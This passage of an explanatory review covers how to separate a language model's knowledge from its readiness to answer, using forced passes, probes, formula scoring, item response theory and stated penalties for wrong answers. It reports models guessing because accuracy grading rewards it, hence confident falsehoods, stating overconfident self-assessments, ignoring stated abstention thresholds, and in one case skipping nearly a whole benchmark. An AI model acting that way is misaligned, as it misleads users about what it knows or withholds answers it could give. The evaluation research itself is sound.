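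Some of the benefit does not depend on what the reasoning contains. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and the model still got 26.2% and 55.4%. Real reasoning did better, partly because it often listed related facts. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it named him after listing the first nine.

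The prompt can affect recall even in models that always reason. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, ran four such models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. They concluded that these models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling what they know. A forced pass should therefore use the same reasoning setting and the same instructions about reasoning as the first pass. Otherwise, the evaluator may attribute an improvement to ruling out abstention when it came from extra reasoning.

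### Knowledge that forced answers miss

Lucky guesses make the forced score too high. It can also be too low, because a model may hold information that it does not produce even when it has to answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge and tried to measure it in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2.

They used about 1,700 questions, each with a single correct answer that is hard to guess, such as who somebody married or which company made a product. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model mark them right or wrong. If the dataset's correct answer was not among the 1,000, they added it. They then scored every answer and defined the model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scored higher.

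This definition allows a comparison between what the model expresses and what its internal activity contains. Gekhman and colleagues measured what the model expresses by scoring answers by the probability that the model would write them, or the probability that it would call them true when asked. To measure what the internal activity contains, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses that activity to predict whether an answer is right. They trained it on separate questions so that it could not simply learn the test answers.

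The probe ranked answers better than any outward measure for all three models and all four types of question. On average, it found 40% more knowledge than the best outward measure, ranging from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

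One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The dataset's answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared among Gemma's 1,000 answers, although "Volvo" did. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the wrong answers.

A forced pass that took each model's single most likely answer would have got 21.2% of the questions right. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates whenever it was missing raised it to 32.0%, but the models could not have achieved that score on their own.

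Whether this counts as knowledge depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, and a user gets no benefit from an answer the model never writes. A probe might also favour a true answer because it suits the question in some general way, although that would rarely be enough to rank it above every wrong answer the model had proposed. Hidden knowledge matters for safety even if it is of little use today, because a different prompt or further training might bring it out, a concern that Gekhman and colleagues also raise. They tested only small models, because sampling and marking 1,000 answers per question would have taken too many resources with larger ones.

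Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in much larger models without looking inside them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction. One pair might ask where the band Oasis played its first concert, and the other which band played its first concert at that club.

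GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this standard, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Across the 13 models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. The size of the gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions, because a single failure among the four questions makes a fact count as unknown, and the passage used to reveal a stored fact may also help the model infer it. Even with looser definitions, a wrong answer to one forced question would be poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

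The forced score also depends on the format of the question. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to write the answer themselves, but no worse when they picked it from a list. A forced pass with options can therefore give a higher score than one without them, even after allowing for lucky guesses. Model B's nine-point lead over model A holds for short written answers under a particular prompt. An evaluator would need to see the lead persist with other wordings, with options and with reasoning switched on before claiming that B simply knows more.

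## Correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing

In a forced pass on a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses count as knowledge. Examiners faced this problem long before language models existed, and they usually correct for it by subtracting a fraction of the wrong answers from the score, because the number of wrong answers roughly indicates how much guessing took place. This method is called formula scoring or the correction for guessing. An evaluator can apply it to answers already collected, without a second run.

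### Deriving the correction

Assume that a test-taker either knows the answer to a question or picks at random among its *C* options. If it guesses on *G* questions, it gets about *G*/*C* of them right and the rest wrong. The lucky guesses look just like knowledge, but there should be one of them for every *C* − 1 wrong guesses. Dividing the number of wrong answers, *W*, by *C* − 1 therefore estimates the number of lucky guesses, which the evaluator subtracts from the number of right answers, *R*:

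Corrected score = *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1).

Skipped questions count as neither right nor wrong. Take a test of 1,000 four-option questions and two models that each know 600 of the answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on the other 400 | 700 | 300 | 0 | 700 − 300/3 = 600 |
| Guesses on 200 and skips 200 | 650 | 150 | 200 | 650 − 150/3 = 600 |

The first model's accuracy is five percentage points higher, although both models know the same amount. The corrected scores are equal, so the correction passes the invariance check as long as the know-or-guess assumption holds.

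The figure of 600 is an average. The number of lucky guesses in 400 tries has a standard deviation of about 8.7, and each lucky guess raises the corrected score by 4/3 of a point, because it adds a right answer and removes a wrong one. The first model's corrected score will therefore usually fall between 577 and 623. The formula subtracts only the average gain from guessing, so a lucky test-taker still scores higher than an unlucky one who knows as much. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, warned against the common belief that the formula cancels lucky guesses.

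If nobody skips a question, the correction can't change a ranking. Every answer that isn't right is then wrong, so on a test of *N* questions the formula becomes (*CR* − *N*)/(*C* − 1), which rises linearly with the number of right answers. Many language model benchmarks offer no way to abstain, so correcting their scores usually doesn't change the models' ranking. The correction is still useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. A score of 40% corrects to 20% on a four-option test and to 33% on a ten-option test.

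### When guesses are not random

In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) called the know-or-guess assumption "usually totally implausible". Someone who doesn't know an answer can often rule out some options.

Suppose the first model can rule out two options on each of the 400 questions it does not know. It guesses between the remaining two and gets half of them right, which makes 800 right and 200 wrong. The formula gives 733. Now give other models exactly the same knowledge, but let them guess less often:

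| Guesses on | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions | 800 | 200 | 0 | 733 |
| 200 questions | 700 | 100 | 200 | 667 |
| No questions | 600 | 0 | 400 | 600 |

The formula fails the invariance check because three models with identical knowledge still get three different scores, in order of their readiness to answer. It reduces the gap between the models that answer most and least readily from 200 points to 133, but doesn't remove it. A score of 733 can be defensible in itself, since being able to rule out options is a kind of knowledge and an evaluator might want to give credit for it.

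Answering a question with *C* options adds (*Cp* − 1)/(*C* − 1) points on average, where *p* is the probability of being right. With four options, a blind guess adds zero points on average, and a guess after ruling out two wrong options adds a third of a point. A model that picks a wrong option because of a false belief loses a third of a point. If the first model confidently picked a wrong option on 100 questions and guessed blindly on the other 300, it would get 675 right and 325 wrong on average. Its corrected score would be about 567, which is lower than the 600 answers it knows.

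Language models can also beat chance without knowing the subject. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes shortcuts that models can use, such as patterns left by the people who wrote the options. If shortcuts let a model get 40% of the 400 unknown questions right, its corrected score would be 680. The paper suggests scoring rules that penalize wrong guesses as one way to deter this, but the usual penalty only removes the gain from blind guessing, so a model whose guesses beat chance still gains by answering. A better check is to show the model the options without the question and see how often it picks the right one.

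Researchers disagree about whether people skip only the questions on which they would have to guess blindly. Frary summarizes several studies that tested this. Cross and Frary (1977) had examinees answer the questions they had omitted and found that they did better than chance, with gains related to personality. Angoff and Schrader (1984) compared large, equivalent groups under different instructions and saw no reason to expect examinees to do better than chance on omitted questions. Albanese (1986) reanalyzed their data and estimated an above-chance rate of correct answers for one phase of the study.

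For language models, the FinCutBench results with and without an "I don't know" option make a direct test possible. If the models had skipped only the questions on which they would guess blindly, the two corrected scores in each row would agree:

| Model | Corrected score, free to abstain | Corrected score, forced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.1% | 17.3% |
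| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.4% | 14.1% |

The more questions a model skipped, the further apart its two scores are. The gap is 35 percentage points for Astra and 4 for Terra.

The formula is therefore a poor substitute for a forced pass when models skip many questions. It works better when applied to the scores from a forced pass, where it only has to adjust the scale so that blind guessing scores zero on average.

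### The guessing parameter

Item response theory handles guessing question by question. It is a family of statistical models that take a table of many test-takers' answers and estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. In the three-parameter version, the probability of a right answer is

P(right) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The parameter *a* sets how steeply the success rate rises with ability. The guessing parameter, *c*, is the success rate when ability is very low. If *c* is 0.25 and a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the fraction after (1 − *c*) is one half, so the probability of a correct answer is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Without guessing, it would be 0.5.

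This keeps the know-or-guess assumption but replaces the fixed number of known answers with a curve. The curve gives the probability that a test-taker knows the answer, and a test-taker who doesn't know it gets it right with probability *c*. The advantage over the classical formula is that *c* can differ from one divided by the number of options. It can be higher for a question with two obviously wrong options and lower for one with a tempting wrong option.

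However, each question has the same *c* for every test-taker, so the parameter can't distinguish a model that spreads its guesses evenly from one that always falls back on option C. The formula also doesn't account for skipped questions, which the evaluator must either count as wrong or leave out, though some extensions treat the tendency to skip as a second trait. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, note that guessing parameters are usually poorly identified, meaning that quite different values fit the answers about equally well. Only test-takers who find a question far too hard provide much evidence about its *c*, and there may be few of them.

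### Penalties and people's willingness to guess

An examiner can also announce the formula before the test, which makes it a penalty, known as negative marking. With four options, a blind guess has a one-in-four chance of earning a point and a three-in-four chance of losing a third of a point. On average it earns nothing, but anyone who can rule out even one option gains by answering.

If all test-takers understood this and cared only about their average score, they would all use the same threshold, but in practice their thresholds differ. Frary recounts that examiners told people for years not to guess when unsure, and that those who ignored the advice tended to outscore equally able people who followed it. Examiners later encouraged people to guess whenever they could rule out an answer, but surveys found that some still wrongly believed random guessing would probably lower their scores.

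Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, measured the effect of such a rule using 9,906 tests from three years of a mathematics contest in Madrid for pupils aged 10 to 17. Each test had 25 questions with five options, and a right answer always earned five points. On the first 13 questions, a wrong answer and a blank both earned zero, but on the last 12, a blank earned one point.

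That reward is equivalent to the classical correction. A blind guess among five options earns one point on average, the same as a blank, and the total score equals four times the corrected score plus the number of questions. But Iriberri and Rey-Biel cite work showing that people who dislike risk leave more blanks under a penalty than under an equivalent reward, so their reward-based design probably understates the effect of a penalty.

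Girls left more blanks than boys even in the first part, where a blank could not help them. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, and it grew by 0.14 when blanks earned a point. The change in scoring widened the girls' deficit in points by 0.05 standard deviations and lowered them by about 10 places in a ranking of roughly 1,000. Contests from earlier years, which used one rule throughout, showed no such shift between the two parts, so tiredness and question order do not explain it. The effect was strongest among high-ability pupils, who stood to lose the most points by skipping.

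In the last two years, pupils also filled in a questionnaire, and Iriberri and Rey-Biel concluded that risk aversion explained most of the difference in skipping. They used an item on how sure pupils had to be before they answered when a blank was worth a point. This is close to asking pupils for their threshold directly, so it's not surprising that their responses predicted who skipped, but the responses are less useful for explaining why the thresholds differed.

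Other studies also found this skipping but differ on whether it hurts scores. According to Iriberri and Rey-Biel, Baldiga's laboratory experiment (2014) found that treating wrong answers and blanks differently widened the gender gap in performance. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Funk and Perrone (2016) randomly varied which final exam questions carried a penalty for more than 500 economics students at a Spanish university. Women outscored men both with and without penalties, and their lead was larger with penalties. Risk aversion affected how often students answered, but not their overall scores.

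The difference also depends on the subject. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* reports that on Turkish university admissions tests, women in the quantitative track skipped more questions than men, especially in mathematics and on hard questions, but fewer in literature. The other tracks showed no significant difference. A person's threshold for answering evidently varies by subject, and an evaluator has no reason to assume that a language model's threshold is constant.

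The SAT, the American university entrance test, penalized wrong answers until its 2016 redesign. Announcing the change, the College Board (2014) described counting only right answers as a "simpler, more transparent model" and encouraged students to answer every question. Adams (2014), in *College Board Unveils ‘Draft’ Materials for New SAT*, reported that the College Board also wanted to discourage test-taking strategies unrelated to the subject, and that questions would have four options instead of five. These changes make blind guesses more common and more often successful, which adds luck to the scores. In return, students no longer have to decide when an answer is worth the risk. Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude from their own data that a rule has to score blanks and wrong answers alike to be neutral between the sexes. But in their contest girls skipped more questions than boys even under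 such a rule, so dropping the penalty reduces the problem without quite removing it.

### Other scoring rules for language models

Language models don't suffer from exam nerves, which removes one objection to complicated scoring rules. Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Check The Scoreboard*, tried several rules from education on 31 models, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (university subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). The prompts stated the scoring rule. They then compared each rule's ranking of the models with the ranking by plain accuracy. The results for ARC show the pattern:

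| Scoring rule | What the model does | How it earns points | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reworded prompt | Picks one option | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.93 |
| Negative marking | Picks one option or abstains | 1 if right, −1/(*C* − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Confidence-based marking | Picks one option and a confidence level | More to win and lose at higher confidence | 0.95 |
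| Answer until correct | Tries again after each wrong answer | Fewer points for each extra attempt | 0.86 |
| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | Share of wrong options listed, or 0 if the right one is listed | 0.80 |

Negative marking changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. This is largely because most models rarely abstained on ARC and MMLU, and without abstentions the corrected score is accuracy on a different scale. GPT-5 got 98.0% of the ARC questions right, for a corrected score of 97.3%, and it scored 97.0% under negative marking.

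Some models did change rank, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell from 15th to 24th on MMLU. Correcting its 86.7% accuracy for guessing gives 82.3%, but it scored 76.7% under negative marking. If its answers were otherwise the same, it must have lost more than five points by skipping questions on which it would have beaten chance. Examinees make the same mistake when they rule out an option but still leave the question blank.

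The answers weren't always the same, however. Llama 3.1 405B scored 68.9% on MMLU under plain accuracy and 79.6% under negative marking. Abstentions can't explain the increase, because a penalty can't raise a score above the share of right answers. Rewording the plain prompt also raised the model's score, to 79.4%, so the original prompt probably suited it badly. Each prompt was run only once, so a moderate change in one model's rank could also be due to the prompt's wording.

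The GPT models in this study were among the least likely to abstain. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, skipped nearly all of FinCutBench. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that evaluators can't assume a company's next model will be as ready to answer as its last.

Elimination scoring is meant to capture partial knowledge, and it seems to help people show it. In *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, the percentage of students who left at least one question blank was an average of 28.3% lower under elimination scoring than under negative marking. A model that can rule out two of four options would earn two thirds of a point for listing them and would not need to guess between the other two.

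Under this rule, though, a model's score still depends on a threshold, which is now how sure the model must be before it eliminates an option. Llama 3.1 70B eliminated fewer options than any other model on ARC and MMLU. The simple version of the rule doesn't correct for guessing either. A model that eliminates two of four options at random keeps the right one half the time and averages a third of a point per question.

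Balepur and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that takes off a full point for eliminating the right answer, so that blind elimination earns nothing on average. Command R7B, a small model, scored 41% on MMLU under the simple rule and 8% under the strict one. Under plain scoring, it had picked the right answer to 63% of the same questions, or about 50% after correcting for guessing. It showed little of that knowledge when it had to name wrong options instead of the right one. The low correlation between elimination and accuracy may therefore be due as much to the unfamiliar task as to partial knowledge.

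Answer-until-correct scoring has no abstentions, since the model keeps trying until it is right. It changed the rankings on the harder SuperGPQA benchmark considerably. GPT-5.2 rose from 18th place to third, and GPT-5 Nano, one of the models least willing to change an answer after being told it was wrong, fell from fourth to 13th. This rule's rankings also agreed best with those of LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the replies they prefer. That is a good reason to use it for predicting what users will like, but its scores depend partly on how well a model takes correction, which is a different ability from knowing the answer.

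### Modelling which wrong option a model picks

All of these rules treat every wrong option the same. This loses nothing if a model that doesn't know the answer picks at random, because its choice of wrong option then contains no information. Fei and colleagues tested whether models do guess at random, using 189 models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, they recorded the probability each model gave to every option letter as the first thing it would write, rather than asking it to commit to an answer.

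They started from the nominal response model, which the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published in 1972. It gives each option two numbers, *d* for its basic appeal and *a* for how its appeal changes with ability, θ. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(*a*θ + *d*). In an invented question with three options, the right one has *a* = 1 and *d* = 0, a tempting wrong one has *a* = 0 and *d* = 0.5, and a silly wrong one has *a* = −1 and *d* = −0.5.

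| Ability (θ) | Right option | Tempting option | Silly option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| 0 | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| 2 | 81% | 18% | 1% |

A test-taker who picks a plausible wrong answer probably knows more than one who picks an implausible one, but ordinary scoring gives both the same mark.

Fei and colleagues added three features for language models. The first accounts for differences in how widely models spread their probabilities, and the second for models that favour a position, such as the first option. The third is a fallback pattern that gradually takes over as a question gets too hard for the model. Each model's pattern is estimated from its answers. One model might spread its guesses evenly, as the classical correction assumes, while another mostly picks B. Random guessing is therefore a special case that can be tested against the data.

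The wrong answers were far from random. Recording which wrong option a model preferred, rather than only whether it was right or wrong, roughly doubled the statistical information about ability in each question. Ability estimates based on incorrect answers alone had a rank correlation of 0.94 with estimates based on all answers.

The full model also predicted unseen answers better than the alternatives. It correctly predicted whether an AI model would get a question right 84.0% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the best model that used only whether answers were right or wrong. For the exact option chosen, the figures were 70.7% and 64.3%. The fallback pattern contributed little to this, since removing it lowered the two results by less than 0.2 percentage points. The study provides strong evidence that wrong answers reflect partial knowledge or shared misconceptions, but much weaker evidence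 that its estimates of each AI model's guessing habits are accurate.

Because the evaluator reads the probabilities directly, the model cannot abstain, and its threshold for answering has no obvious way to affect the estimate. In this respect the method resembles a forced pass, but it is more limited. It needs the probabilities of the options, which some providers reveal only in part or not at all, and it measures only what a model can pick out without reasoning.

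## Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

The usual penalty on a multiple-choice exam is just large enough to cancel the average gain from blind guessing. An evaluator can choose a larger penalty, apply it to any kind of question and state it in the prompt. If the model follows the rule, the evaluator knows its threshold from the rule. In most experiments so far, models have followed such rules only partly or not at all.

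### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A model graded on plain accuracy scores zero when it abstains, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

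In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of this paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compared models to students who bluff on exams. They imagined two models that differ only in what they do when unsure: one admits its uncertainty and the other guesses. The one that guesses gets the higher accuracy, so a developer who chooses by accuracy will choose it. They think this helps explain why models still produce hallucinations (confident falsehoods) after training meant to remove them. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined for the 2026 version, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. OpenAI's post about the preprint, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

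### The break-even rule

Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

points from giving it. This is more than zero only if *p* is greater than

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

A threshold of *t* requires a penalty of *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% require penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points.

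A reward for abstaining can replace the penalty. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0, subtracting *t* from all three and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version's scores of 1, 0 and −*L*, so the same decisions are best under both. Kalai and colleagues mostly used the reward in their experiments, considering it simpler to explain. In the prompt, they told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below, say, 75%, and explained that an abstention would score as 75% correct.

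If a prompt states both a threshold and a penalty, the two have to match. Moon points out that the preprint's sample wording paired a 75% threshold with a two-point penalty, which breaks even at 67%.

To see what the rule asks of a model, return to model B, which answers 500 of its 1,000 questions and gets 400 of them right. Suppose its questions fall into five groups and it can tell them apart:

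| Chance of being right | Questions | Right if answered | Answered by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 190 | Yes |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | Yes |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| 35% | 200 | 70 | No |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | No |

B can ignore the stated penalty and answer the same 500 questions every time, or it can follow the rule:

| Penalty | Threshold | Score if B ignores the rule | Groups to answer under the rule | Score if B follows the rule |
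|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 400 | All five | 500 |
| 1 | 50% | 300 | 95% and 80% | 300 |
| 3 | 75% | 100 | 95% and 80% | 200 |
| 9 | 90% | −500 | 95% only | 100 |

B's knowledge is 50% throughout. When the stated penalty is zero, the rule requires B to answer every question, so that run is a forced pass. At any other penalty, the score also depends on B's discrimination and on whether B follows the rule.

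### How o4-mini and GPT-5-mini changed places

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first without stating a scoring rule and then with a stated penalty of zero for wrong answers and an instruction never to abstain.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
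| o4-mini, zero penalty stated | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, zero penalty stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a rule, o4-mini scored 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini. Under the new instruction, both models answered nearly everything, and GPT-5-mini scored 1.6 points higher. The first gap therefore came from o4-mini's greater readiness to answer, since a lead based on knowledge should have lasted. The instruction barely changed o4-mini's score because it had rarely abstained before.

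GPT-5-mini had also tended to abstain on questions it was more likely to get wrong. Its abstention rate fell by 61.7 points, and its share of right answers rose by 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the newly answered questions right, compared with 43% of those it had already been answering.

Both differences between the models are statistically significant, but a lead of 1.6 points under a single prompt is weak evidence that GPT-5-mini knows more in general. The example also complicates the argument that incentives lead models to guess, because GPT-5-mini abstained on nearly two thirds of the questions even though this lowered its accuracy.

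### Four frontier models under stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues then tested four more capable models on SimpleQA, with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The scores are averages per question, and a model that always abstained would score zero at every penalty.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, zero penalty stated | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 | Score at penalty 9 |
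|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

As with o4-mini, the first two columns show that a gap between models can partly reflect how readily they answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5 with no rule stated, but only 4 points behind when the prompt told both to guess. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the other three mostly survived, so most of that lead seems to reflect knowledge.

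The models responded to the penalties, abstaining more at each step up in the threshold, with one exception. Stating the rule also raised scores. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 to answers given without a stated rule, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02, compared with 0.18 and 0.22 when the prompt stated the penalty.

But the models did not adjust enough to the penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at penalty 9 means fewer than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were right. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a model overestimated its chances of being right, or estimated them well but didn't apply the threshold.

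Nor do scores at high penalties measure knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro knew the most and had the lowest score at penalty 9. Moon ran OLMo 3 7B, a much smaller model, on 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA. It got 6% right with no rule stated, but it scored −1.17 at penalty 9, within the range of the four frontier models, because it abstained on 86% of the questions. (The questions and graders differed, so this is only a rough comparison.)

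The case study mainly tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut errors, but when no rule was stated it also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer judged on accuracy would reject the method. With stated penalties, the method raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5 at penalty 1. Scores also rose at penalty zero, but there the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

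### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A prompt that states a penalty also mentions abstaining, and the mention alone might make a model abstain more. Moon separated the two effects in the 12 open model versions, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Using the wording from Kalai and colleagues, Moon varied the stated threshold on 500 short factual questions, with and without the extra line that limits replies to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rates:

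| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

In every column, the extra line raised abstention by about 50 points or more. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the stricter threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

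A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more. But four of the other open models Moon tested abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points. Other changes in wording had larger effects. At the 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced average abstention rates of 35% and 10% in the main 12 versions, while a request to say "I don't know" when unsure, with no threshold, produced 55%.

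Moon argues that following a stated threshold helps only if abstention is an available reply, the model applies the threshold to a probability of being right, and it has a usable estimate of that probability. A rise in abstention may only mean that the prompt has made abstention available.

One check on the second is whether decisions are monotonic, meaning that they change in only one direction as the threshold rises. If a model thinks an answer has a 40% chance of being right, it should decline at a threshold of 50% and at every higher one. A model that declines a question at 50% and answers it at 90% can't be following the rule, unless the stated threshold changed its estimate. Moon compared decisions at five thresholds without the extra line and found at least one such reversal on 13.5% of the questions on average, and on 40% for the released version of OLMo 3. With the line, and with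 only three thresholds compared, the average was 2%. But a model that abstains on nearly everything has few chances to reverse itself, so passing this check doesn't prove that it follows the rule.

Moon also tested the second requirement with prompts that showed a model one of its own answers, stated the chance that it was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. When the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, a model following the rule should start withholding answers with a 70% chance of being right but still give those with a 95% chance. On a scale where exact compliance scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger open models scored higher, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31. But when these two answered real questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold still changed their abstention rate by only about three points.

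For the third requirement, the models had some useful information that their decisions did not reflect. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used graded answers to convert its response into a realistic probability, and accepted the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. This procedure accepted 46% of answers at the 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, 71% of the accepted answers were right, and the procedure clearly outscored the models' own decisions with the extra line. At the higher thresholds, the advantage was small or uncertain. The advantage also depended on suitable graded answers. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the procedure did worse at the 75% threshold than abstaining on every question.

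### Confidence and decisions in larger models

Larger models seem to make more use of their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to GPT-4o and three open models with 27 to 671 billion parameters. They had each model choose an option and recorded the probability it gave to that choice. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. The models abstained more on questions where their confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times as strong an effect on abstention as the other explanations tested, such as the question's topic.

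To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers directly changed the confidence of Gemma 3, the 27-billion-parameter model. They measured how its internal activity differed between questions it answered with high and low confidence, then added or subtracted that difference while it worked on new questions. The model abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it.

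In the last phase, the prompt stated a confidence threshold for answering, and the models abstained more as it rose. But they did not actually use the stated number as their cutoff. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. A model applying that threshold would have answered every question, since even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

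Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a more negative result in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and asked them to answer or abstain and to state their confidence. The abstention rate hardly changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

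The results were worst on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Wang and colleagues divided each score by one plus the penalty to make scores comparable across penalties. The ten models scored between −0.52 and −0.86, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. To score that low, each model must have given wrong answers to more than half of all the questions on average, even though the penalty for a wrong answer was at least ten times the reward for a right one.

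Wang and colleagues then applied the break-even rule to the models' stated confidence, discarding any answer whose confidence fell below the threshold. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. The researchers conclude that models can often gauge their own uncertainty but don't use this when deciding whether to answer.

That is only part of the explanation, because all ten models still scored below zero after the correction. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, which was far too high for these questions. A model that really had an 89% chance of being right should answer at any penalty up to about 8. The models therefore failed to abstain partly because they were overconfident and partly because they didn't apply the rule. At the high penalties, Gemini 3 Flash made the decision that the rule implied for its own stated confidence only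 40% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so only 26% of the time.

It is unclear why the frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues responded to stated penalties while these models did not. Wang and colleagues stated the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold, which may have been harder than following a stated threshold. But Kalai and colleagues also tried stating penalties in a small test and saw similar performance. The two studies also used different models and questions, and it may be harder for a model to estimate its chance of being right on an expert-level problem than on a short factual question.

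### How little training it takes to change abstention

Training can change how often a model abstains much more easily than it can add knowledge. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained small reasoning models on a single problem asking for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but the problem doesn't give the initial rate. In each of ten updates, each model attempted the problem 32 times, and the training moved its word-by-word probabilities toward those of a frozen copy of itself that had been told to abstain if a question was unanswerable.

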